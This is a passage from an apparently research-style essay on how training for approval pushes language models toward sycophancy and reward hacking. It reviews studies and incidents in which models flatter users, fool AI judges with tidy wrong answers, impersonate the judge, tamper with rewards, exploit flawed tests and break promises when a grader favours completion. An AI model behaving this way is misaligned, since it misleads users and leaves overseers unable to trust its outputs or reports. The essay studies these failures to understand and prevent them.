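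OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the sycophantic update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

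The model had passed OpenAI's review with generally good scores on the standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a random group given the new version with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

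The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal. If users like being flattered, flattery will raise both the reward in training and approval in the test. An independent check needs a different source, such as experts' impressions or a test designed to detect sycophancy.

The GPT‑4o sycophancy episode is the clearest known case of the problem in a major product, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and published no figures that would separate the effect of user feedback from that of the other changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with answers that users come to regret, but a user who never discovers that an answer is false may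 stay satisfied with it.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have contributed in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a description of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. This effect occurs during use, without further training.

### Reactions in deployed chatbots

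Meta has published a controlled test with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers of the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, a reaction that users add to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

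They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but each gave predicted hearts a different weight (0, 0.1 or 0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in predicted hearts | Change in actual hearts | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
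|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +18% | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +33% | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Most of the gain predicted at the higher weight appeared with real users, so it did not come only from exploiting the reward model. The number of hearts per 100,000 messages rose from about 100 to 128. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

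The helpfulness score came from a separate reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its drop of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. Users and annotators therefore seem to have preferred different answers, although nobody asked annotators to compare the new ones. Han and colleagues also found that the heart predictor distinguished factual from non-factual answers poorly. They considered it useful only for improving tone and relied on the other rewards for the rest.

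The extra goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking but not of a blind spot. Users often give a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model treated the farewell as the cause of the heart. The most heavily optimized version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The more cheerful tone is a better candidate for unearned approval, but establishing that would require measuring whether the answers became less accurate, and Han and colleagues published no such measurement.

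A later project at Meta relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company trained AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be more engaging. Meta used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward because users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. It used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, and the best result was a 19.4% rise in activity among people who used the characters. Engagement was both the goal and the measure of success, so these tests can't show whether the conversations were good for users.

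The eighth version failed because training had exploited the reward model without pleasing people. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored this version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but user activity fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat any rate above 65% as a warning that they have optimized too far.

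## When exploiting people pays more than sound play

Optimization favors exploiting people only when doing so scores higher than sound play or correct answers. Programs trained purely through self-play have beaten human experts at games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the games being competitive.

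### Pure opposition and shared goals

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let $u(a,b)$ be the program's payoff when it plays strategy $a$ and the opponent plays $b$. A sound program picks the strategy $a^*$ with the best guaranteed payoff, $V$. By definition,

$$u(a^*, b) \ge V \quad \text{for every } b$$

so a human mistake can leave the program's payoff at $V$ or raise it, but can't push it lower. In an example that Carroll and colleagues give, the program chooses a branch that guarantees 3 points, the person then errs, and the program gets 7. It needed no information about people to profit from the error.

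The guarantee no longer holds when both players share the same payoff. In the second example, the program heads for a branch where the two players could earn 8 points together. The person makes the wrong choice there, and both get 1, the worst result in the game. A program that plans for good play from its partner can therefore do very badly when that partner is human.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They built two models that imitate human play, one for training agents and one for testing them, using about 16 recorded games between people in each of five kitchens. An agent trained with the first model did much better alongside the second than agents that had trained only with other programs. When 60 people played with the agents, the one trained with the human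 model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited there for soup while the person filled the other.

The gain was smaller with people than with the imitation, probably because people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them. Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation, that an erratic partner prepares an agent for more situations, whether or not that partner plays like a person. They thought this unlikely, but later work supports it. *OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes most of the self-play agents' trouble with unfamiliar partners to the narrow range of situations in their training. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), an agent trained with varied self-play partners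 in varied kitchens beat earlier methods when paired with imitations of people, and users found it more adaptable and less frustrating. So even in cooperative games, an agent needs to cope with partners who don't play as it would, but it may not need to learn about people specifically.

### Careless and careful poker players

Sound play automatically profits from some mistakes, but usually less than exploiting them would. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gives figures for Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, against opponents who follow fixed rules. The first two columns of numbers below show average winnings per hand, and the last shows the difference between them, which is the most that exploitation could add.

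| Opponent | Equilibrium play | Best response | Room for exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maniac", raises almost always | 0.37 | 2.37 | 2.00 |
| Random player | 0.66 | 2.38 | 1.72 |
| "Calling station", only ever calls | 0.64 | 1.47 | 0.83 |
| "Nit", plays few hands | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| "Rock", cautious and rarely raises | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

Their program received a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against strong programs, earlier versions of itself and a set of flawed players. It won an average of 1.10 big blinds per hand against the flawed players it had trained against and 1.16 against twelve new ones, while equilibrium play would have earned 0.41 and 0.53. It gained most against the wildest opponents and little against the nit and the rock. When the researchers hid the earlier hands, its winnings fell by about half.

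Caen and colleagues' network shows the same pattern. It earned more than equilibrium play against all six opponents with an exploitability of 0.46 or higher, and less against all three at 0.25 or lower. Caen and colleagues suspect that it did poorly against the player who called too often because it bluffed too much, and such a player seldom folds. Exploiting a nearly sound opponent gains little, so even a small misjudgement can outweigh the gain.

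Real players' mistakes may be less regular than those of these artificial opponents, and real players can change how they play.

### Playing from behind

An opponent's weakness alone does not make exploitation worthwhile. Chess beginners blunder constantly, but an engine that starts with all its pieces already beats them in practically every game by playing good moves, so setting traps can hardly improve its results.

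A handicap changes this, because sound play guarantees only a loss for an engine that starts a queen down. The inequality still holds, but the engine can score only through its opponent's mistakes, which is why the Leela developers trained on imitations of people.

Something similar may hold for a model that learns from approval. Let $p$ be the share of its answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that evaluators accept, and $f$ their false positive rate. Its approval rate is

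$$A = pt + (1-p)f$$

The model can raise $A$ by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Raising accuracy by one percentage point adds $t - f$ points of approval, and raising the false positive rate by one point adds $1 - p$.

Suppose evaluators accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If a model is right 20% of the time, its approval rate rises by 0.4 percentage points when its accuracy rises by one point, and by 0.8 points when the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accept rises by one point. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the gains are 0.4 and 0.1 points. If both kinds of improvement are equally easy, training favours persuasion in the first model and accuracy in the second. On problems a model can't solve at all, training can only reward persuasion.

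The formula also suggests that persuasion can reinforce itself. As $f$ rises, $t - f$ shrinks, so getting better at passing off wrong answers makes right answers less valuable.

This parallel is an inference from the game results and some arithmetic. No known experiment has established it for human evaluators, though Chandna and colleagues' repaired reading experiment is consistent with it, since accuracy rose once the model had the text it needed to find the right answer.

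### Zhou's test with a model as judge

The most direct test of the inference so far uses language models as judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them itself, without access to the correct answer. Training made answers like the accepted ones more likely. Zhou checked the final numbers against the known solutions but did not use the results in training.

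In the main experiment, Zhou deliberately handicapped the model by making it answer in a rigid format with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. This kept its accuracy low on problems it could otherwise mostly solve. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

The judge and the policy started as the same model, but Zhou ruled out a more lenient judge as the cause by having the original, untrained judge grade the answers. On a sample of 128 problems, the original judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. The wrong answers it newly accepted were tidy and on average shorter than before, but contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate did not inflate, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. So rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation,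 and this training method could improve the handicapped model's accuracy only a little, even with a perfect reward.

The self-reinforcing effect occurs here too. Before training, the judge accepted right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones. After training, the difference was 6 points, so the model gained very little by being right.

### The limit on the gap

Zhou measures the damage by the gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's accuracy. Subtracting $p$ from the approval formula gives

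$$A - p = (1-p)f - p(1-t) \le 1 - p$$

The gap is the share of answers the judge wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. It can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because those are the only ones the judge can wrongly accept.

| Model and task | Accuracy at the start | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, maths, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
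| 8 billion parameters, maths, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, maths, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | – |

The gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13 when the models could reason and got 76% to 88% of the problems right. On the factual questions from the TruthfulQA test, the judge was on balance too strict.

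The handicap parallel predicts this, but the result is weaker support than it looks. The gap can't exceed the share of answers a model gets wrong, so more accurate models would show a smaller gap even if training pushed every model equally hard towards persuasion. The low-accuracy results are more informative, because there the gap came close to its limit when it didn't have to.

The reasoning model gave few wrong answers, but the judge still accepted more than half of them (last column). Someone who relies on a mostly accurate model will therefore get fewer wrong answers, but those answers may be no easier to spot. One likely reason is that a model can't use a different style for its wrong answers if it can't identify them. Training may reward a confident, orderly style even in a very accurate model, because that style raises approval of its right answers. The same style then makes its remaining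 errors convincing.

A strong incentive doesn't guarantee exploitation either. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that answered correctly about 24% of the time. The judge's pass rate became inflated in three runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

### Errors that fool other judges

The training seems to have found more than the quirks of one particular judge, because other judges also accepted a larger share of wrong answers after it. Zhou had models that took no part in the training grade the answers from before and after it. A Llama model's false positive rate rose from 48% to 57%, a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%, and a larger Qwen model's from 57% to 77%.

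Requiring several judges to agree helped, but most wrong answers still passed. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only unanimously passed 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable run, and 65% on average over three runs. When the model was rewarded for the panel's unanimous approval, the panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

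Zhou argues that this happens because all such judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Anything that makes an answer look more plausible therefore raises its chances with every judge at once, and no rule for combining their votes can undo that.

However, Zhou tested no people. These judges are all language models that learned from similar kinds of text, so their shared errors don't show that people would make the same ones. A hurried person might well overlook a mistake in a neat calculation, but someone with a calculator and a minute to spare would catch it.

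### A judge that answers first

Zhou also found an effective remedy on the maths problems, which was to require the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown. This brought the false positive rate down to 0.012, compared with 0.719 when the same judge was only told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure. The judge could see the answer under review in both cases.

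A judge that solves each problem independently and requires an exact match will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The judge was able to solve these problems, but its false positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its own despite the instruction.

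Zhou also used an independent judge as the reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. The handicapped model could no longer earn reward through persuasion, but its accuracy barely changed.

The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. In a programming test, Zhou had a judge pick the best of 16 candidate programs. Making the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. The method also relies on answers that can be matched exactly, which essays and advice don't have.

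### The judge's ability or the gap in ability

In poker, how much a player can gain by exploiting an opponent depends on how badly the opponent plays. With judges, exploitation might instead depend on the difference in ability, and start when a model becomes more capable than its judge. To test these two explanations, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K against judges of various sizes, in twelve combinations. The judges stayed fixed, answered only yes or no, and never saw the correct solution.

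Wang measured how deeply each judge was fooled by how much of the possible rise in its false positive rate actually took place. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the rate has risen by 40 of a possible 80 points, or 0.5. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three judges from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Judge's parameters | Model's accuracy, before and after | Answers accepted, before and after | Depth |
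|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 61%, 43% | 78%, 99% | 0.97 |
| 3 billion | 61%, 59% | 69%, 90% | 0.65 |
| 7 billion | 61%, 61% | 66%, 78% | 0.41 |

Across all twelve combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Size alone didn't determine how deeply a judge was fooled, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended up between 0.37 and 0.85.

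Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance for which the two explanations make different predictions. One compared the smaller model against the 3-billion-parameter judge with the larger model against the 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge's lead over the model was greater in the first pairing, so if the lead were decisive, that judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, training fooled it about 3.5 times sooner. The second comparison favored the same explanation. But twelve combinations are too few to separate the explanations statistically, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they judged. The study therefore provides little evidence about a model far more capable than its judge, the case that most worries people about future systems.

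Wang's results also complicate the handicap parallel. If models turned to persuasion because they lacked ability, the weaker model should have fooled each judge more. It clearly did so with the 3-billion-parameter judge (0.82 against 0.65), but the two models hardly differed with the other two judges. The larger model could also have improved honestly, since rewarding it for correct answers raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points. But when the reward came from the weakest judge in the table, its accuracy fell by 18 points while approval approached 100%, because that judge gave little extra reward for correct answers.

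Wang found weaker transfer than Zhou did. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter judge hardly fooled a Llama model, and those that had fooled the two larger judges transferred to it only partly.

### When honest gains come first

Training may also begin with honest improvement and turn to persuasion later. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style maths, with a weaker one as the judge. In one experiment, they instructed the model to give wrong answers, but training on the judge's approval overrode the instruction and the model went back to solving the problems correctly. The researchers suggest that this was the easier way to win, as the analogy with games would predict for a capable model.

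But without such an instruction, the model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, while the judge's approval continued to rise. Training on correct answers reached 77%, so the model could still have become more accurate when it turned to persuasion, but fooling the judge had become easier. Some of its methods, such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge, would probably fail with people.

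### Flattery by a model that knows the answer

The parallel breaks down most clearly where evaluators dislike the right answer. So far $t$ has been larger than $f$, so evaluators accept right answers more often than wrong ones. This can reverse when a user holds a false belief. Suppose such users approve of 40% of corrections and 60% of answers that endorse the belief. Each extra percentage point of accuracy then lowers the model's approval by 0.2 percentage points. A model that always corrects the belief gets 40% approval and could get 60% by always endorsing it instead.

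Ability doesn't prevent this, because the model can already find the right answer. The Chatbot Arena preferences discussed earlier suggest that such cases occur, and in the tests by Yang and colleagues, some models found the right answer and then abandoned it. Zhou's and Wang's maths problems can't show this effect, because their judges had no belief of their own to defend.

More capable models should have less need to bluff on hard problems, but they would still be rewarded for telling people what they want to hear. Chess has no equivalent of that reward, because a good move keeps its value whatever the opponent thinks of it.

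## Whether the system learns a model of the human

A model that abandons a right answer to please a user has fitted its output to a human error, but it may not have predicted that error. Leela's odds network predicts human moves because its developers trained it on human-like play, but an RLHF policy is trained only to produce answers that score well, not to predict what evaluators will overlook.

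### Habit, prediction and use

The strong conclusion makes two claims, that a system represents people's errors and that it acts on them. Together with the weak conclusion, this gives three things to look for:

- A habit is a tendency to produce outputs that people overrate. "Always play paper" is the equivalent in a game.
- A prediction is information inside the system about where people will go wrong.
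- Use means that the prediction helps determine the output.

A system can predict its evaluators' errors without using those predictions. A language model's training text includes many accounts of people who trusted a confident fraud, so the model can probably predict when people will mistake confidence for knowledge even before RLHF begins. Showing that a finished model can describe its evaluators' errors is therefore weak evidence that it uses predictions of them.

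Outputs on the training tasks also can't show whether a system has learned a habit or is using a model of the annotators, because both win approval in the same way. An error that training never rewarded can distinguish them. Suppose annotators check neither unit conversions nor quotations, and the training prompts involve only unit conversions. A habit of bluffing through conversions gives little reason to expect more invented quotations. A system that uses a prediction of what annotators leave unchecked could start inventing quotations as soon as they would make an answer more impressive. The two errors have to be quite different for this test to work, since a confident tone learned on medical questions will probably turn up in legal answers even if it is only a habit.

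Researchers can also intervene by changing the model's information about the evaluator, or disabling the internal prediction, and checking whether the output changes. Joshi's comparison of search methods comes close to this for chess, since the engine won far more games when a long search retained the opponent's predicted replies. The engine was clearly using its predictions, although the opponent was a program and some of the predicted errors may not have been typically human.

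No known experiment has applied these tests to a policy trained on the judgements of real people. The closest ones use automated graders, reward models or AI judges.

### The debate between Simplicia and Doomimir

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), by Zack M. Davis, presents the disagreement as a dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster. Doomimir argues that people who press a thumbs-up button will make mistakes, and that training therefore pushes a model towards "playing the training game", by which he means modelling the process that assigns rewards instead of adopting the goals its developers intended. Simplicia finds the argument plausible as philosophy, but asks why biased ratings should do more harm than the mostly wrong labels that image classifiers can learn from. One reason is that raters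 who share a blind spot can make the wrong label the most common one.

The discussion under the post continued in the characters' voices, though the commenter writing as Doomimir warned that they did not necessarily endorse everything they said in that role. Simplicia cites Christiano's 2015 distinction between two systems for labelling videos. One predicts the label a person would give, while the other works out what the video shows in roughly the way a person would. If a video shows a written offer of $100 for the label "apple", the first system may answer "apple", because a person might take the money. Simplicia thinks language models are more like the second system, in that they reason with human concepts rather than about the human.

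Doomimir replies that a system can learn raters' errors one at a time, long before it has anything like a full model of the rater. His example is a robot hand that learned from people's judgements of what they saw. It was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people watching. This illustrates the weak conclusion very well but gives little support to the strong one, because the system had learned from scratch, without any human text, and hovering there simply earned good ratings.

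Simplicia also argues that a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that the KL penalty keeps it near that starting point. GPT-4 could describe how to bribe or threaten a rater, but it didn't try. Doomimir answers that empty threats and promises are poor ways to get a high rating, so their absence shows little. He also thinks pretraining makes raters' errors easier to exploit, since human text is full of information about them. The earlier KL arithmetic supports Simplicia on bribery and Doomimir on flattery. Doomimir's claim that larger models exploit rater mistakes more often rests on hearsay, and Simplicia asks for details.

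If Doomimir is right about pretraining, predicting the human is the easy part. It is unclear whether training for approval leads the model to use those predictions when it chooses an answer.

### Evidence for habit

If a policy used predictions of its judge's errors, it should begin with the error the judge makes most readily. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested something very close to this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. Some AI judges used this way accept empty answers, such as a single curly bracket or the words "Thought process:".

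Lyu and colleagues expected the policy to settle first on the string with the highest exposure, which is how often the policy already produces the string multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A string that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns 2.4 rewards per hundred answers, while one that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns 0.9. Reinforcement should therefore favor the first string, even though the second fools the judge more reliably when it appears.

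The untrained policy almost never wrote such strings (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates. The policy exploited a string in 12 of the 36 main runs. The string it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. In six further runs with two added strings, the policy always exploited the string with higher exposure first, including in four runs where the judge accepted the other string more often.

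More effective strings sometimes replaced the earlier ones, but only if the policy was still producing them, as one would expect from reinforcement alone. Exploitation appeared only on problems the policy rarely solved, which fits the parallel with playing a game from a losing position.

This is the best evidence for habit, but it comes from a small model and meaningless strings. A model could not learn from ordinary human text that a judge accepts a curly bracket. That text does contain plenty of information about how people trust confident experts, so a larger model might find that kind of error by prediction.

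Sycophancy in finished models also looks partly habitual. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average. The rate varied by no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model, depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner, intermediate or advanced. A model that predicted who would notice an error would presumably have agreed with beginners more often. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that mirroring of a user's political perspective increased only when models could accurately infer the user's views. That requires information about the user's opinions, but not about their mistakes.

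### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) came closest to testing whether a system will exploit an error it was never rewarded for exploiting. The researchers taught a language model about errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that this training had never rewarded. A language model can therefore use information about an evaluator's errors to exploit them without practising each exploit. However, the researchers supplied both the information and the initial practice, and the errors were those of reward models, not humans.

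The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes related work in which models that succeeded at easy forms of gaming became more likely to exploit evaluators later. In some cases the models tampered with their reward, although they hadn't been trained on tampering. This also goes beyond repeating a rewarded trick, but a model can attack the scoring system without predicting anyone's mistakes.

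In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether large-scale reinforcement learning makes a model act on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how a model behaves, so neither copy could simply imitate a described behavior.

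Naming a rival authority was essential because, in early trials, a model that had learned only one authority's preference often assumed that the others shared it. Such a model might write what the grader likes because it expects users to like it too.

The researchers applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

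| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run, so the later model's honesty depended heavily on the grader's apparent preferences. A habit of breaking promises alone would have produced similar rates in both columns. Harmless coding-style choices showed a similar trend. The grader's apparent preferences gained influence during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed little.

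Training that directly rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. On one style choice, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the figures were 2 and 15.

These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use its beliefs about a grader, but they concern the grader's preferences rather than its mistakes. The experiment didn't test whether a model would exploit a mistake it predicted, though a model that follows whatever the grader rewards presumably would. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The evaluation organization METR reported in August 2026 that agents in one incident had tried to learn how they were scored, but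 that scoring was also automated.

### Predictions inside the model

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked the order in which prediction and exploitation appear. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on the verdicts of a flawed set of automated tests. During training, they repeatedly showed it a fixed set of programs and asked whether each solved its task, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong program might pass.

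The model passed the researchers' threshold for assessing correctness at about step 27, for predicting the test results at step 47, and for explaining the tests' flaws at step 103. Sustained exploitation began only around step 164. Among versions that still exploited the tests in fewer than 5% of answers, those with high scores on all three measures exploited them in 37% of answers 20 steps later, compared with only 5% for those with low scores.

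Beigi and colleagues then changed the evaluator without telling the model. When they fixed two of the three known flaws, the model concentrated on the third, and its explanations of that flaw improved 12 to 17 steps before it began exploiting the flaw more. The model thus resembles the system described at the outset, which exploits whatever better annotators still miss. But training had rewarded exploiting all three flaws from the start, so the model did not have to discover a new one.

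When the researchers switched to a reliable reward, exploitation fell from 40% to 3% of answers, but the model's ability to predict and explain the tests' errors hardly changed. After they brought back the flawed tests, sustained exploitation reappeared in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A dormant habit could also explain such a fast relapse, so the more important evidence comes from removing the patterns of internal activity associated with predicting the errors. This reduced exploitation by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy outside the evaluation fell only from 61% to 59%. The model also failed more tasks in ordinary ways, so the intervention did not affect exploitation alone.

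Anthropic has reported similar signs in its own models, according to Højmark and colleagues. By monitoring Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, it detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, so the model had been using that representation to earn reward.

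An early research update, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026), identified a pattern of activity in Qwen3.6-27B that differs between prompts where the stated evaluator is a human and prompts where it is a script. Pushing the model towards the human side increased sycophancy on three benchmarks, although the researchers list this among their less certain results. It also made the model's answers on TruthfulQA more accurate, at least when the push was moderate, so the model wasn't simply repeating people's false beliefs.

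Pushing the model towards automated grading made it give more answers that it knew to be false. In some of these cases, it identified the correct answer but reasoned that trivia tests often count a common misconception as right. An error it expected from the evaluator therefore determined its answer. But the supposed error was a test's rather than a person's, and there is no evidence that training for approval taught the model to act on it.

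A commenter noticed that the prompts varied both the judge and the criterion, because scripts checked for exact correctness while people rated overall quality. In the commenter's own tests, the two differences contributed about equally to the pattern. The extra sycophancy may therefore come as much from expecting to be judged on overall quality as from expecting a human judge.

### Telling the model who is judging

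If a model can adjust its answers to its evaluator, developers might benefit from telling it about the evaluator's weaknesses. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, then describes a better evaluator when people use the model. It builds on a worry from Christiano and others (2021) that a model may hold the truth internally but report what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

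In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to judge whether a user had solved a simple addition problem correctly. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. A label in the prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, a level not used in training.

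| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages don't show that six of the nine runs with correct labels learned to follow the label while three stayed sycophantic. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant. When asked for an "unbiased" article, the model produced an even-handed one 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 82.0% for the original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles.

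In both experiments, a model adapted to a described evaluator outside the range it trained on. It could do this without learning much about the human. In the addition task, rejecting wrong answers already earned more reward whenever the label was below 100%, so a simple rule about the number would be enough. Ordinary RLHF provides no such label, so a policy would have to infer its evaluators' weaknesses from the prompt or from what training had rewarded. The labels also helped only when they matched the reward, so developers can't use the method against a blind spot they haven't noticed.

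## Human opponents and human judges

A chess player's mistake improves the engine's position, but an evaluator's mistake doesn't change the answer. For example, a program with a bug still has the bug after an evaluator approves it.

Chess would resemble RLHF more closely if every game stopped at move 30 and an amateur spectator decided which player had the better position. An engine trained on those judgments would learn to reach positions that look winning to amateurs. It might even get worse at chess, because the amateurs would prefer a spectacular losing position to a quiet winning one.

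An engine that plays soundly can only benefit from its opponent's mistakes. When a person is judging answers, however, a mistake can make the better answer lose. A model trained on human approval can therefore ignore how people err only if some form of feedback training also has a strategy that is safe whatever mistakes the judge makes.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One family of methods borrows equilibrium play directly from game theory. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers to the same prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two policies then compete, and each one's payoff is the probability that a person would prefer its answer. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Training looks for

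$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is the policy that does best against its toughest rival. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), which develops the method further, notes that this policy wins at least 50% of comparisons against any other policy.

The method can handle preferences that form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, people choose among three answers, A, B and C. One third of them prefer B to A, another third prefer A to C, the rest prefer C to B, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. Each answer beats one rival two thirds of the time and loses to the other two thirds of the time, as in a noisy game of rock-paper-scissors. Giving each answer a single score can't represent this cycle. If the first group shrinks to 30% and the others grow to 35% each, a reward model scores A slightly above the rest, and a policy that maximizes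 the score always gives A. The equilibrium policy gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%.

This protects a variety of tastes, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that most judges share. Suppose there is one right answer and one wrong answer, and 60% of people prefer the wrong one. Against a rival that gives the right answer, the wrong answer gets 60% of the votes and the right answer gets 50%. Against a rival that gives the wrong answer, the wrong answer gets 50% and the right answer gets 40%. The wrong answer does better in both cases, so the equilibrium policy gives it every time. The guarantee still holds, since no rival can win more than half the votes against this policy.

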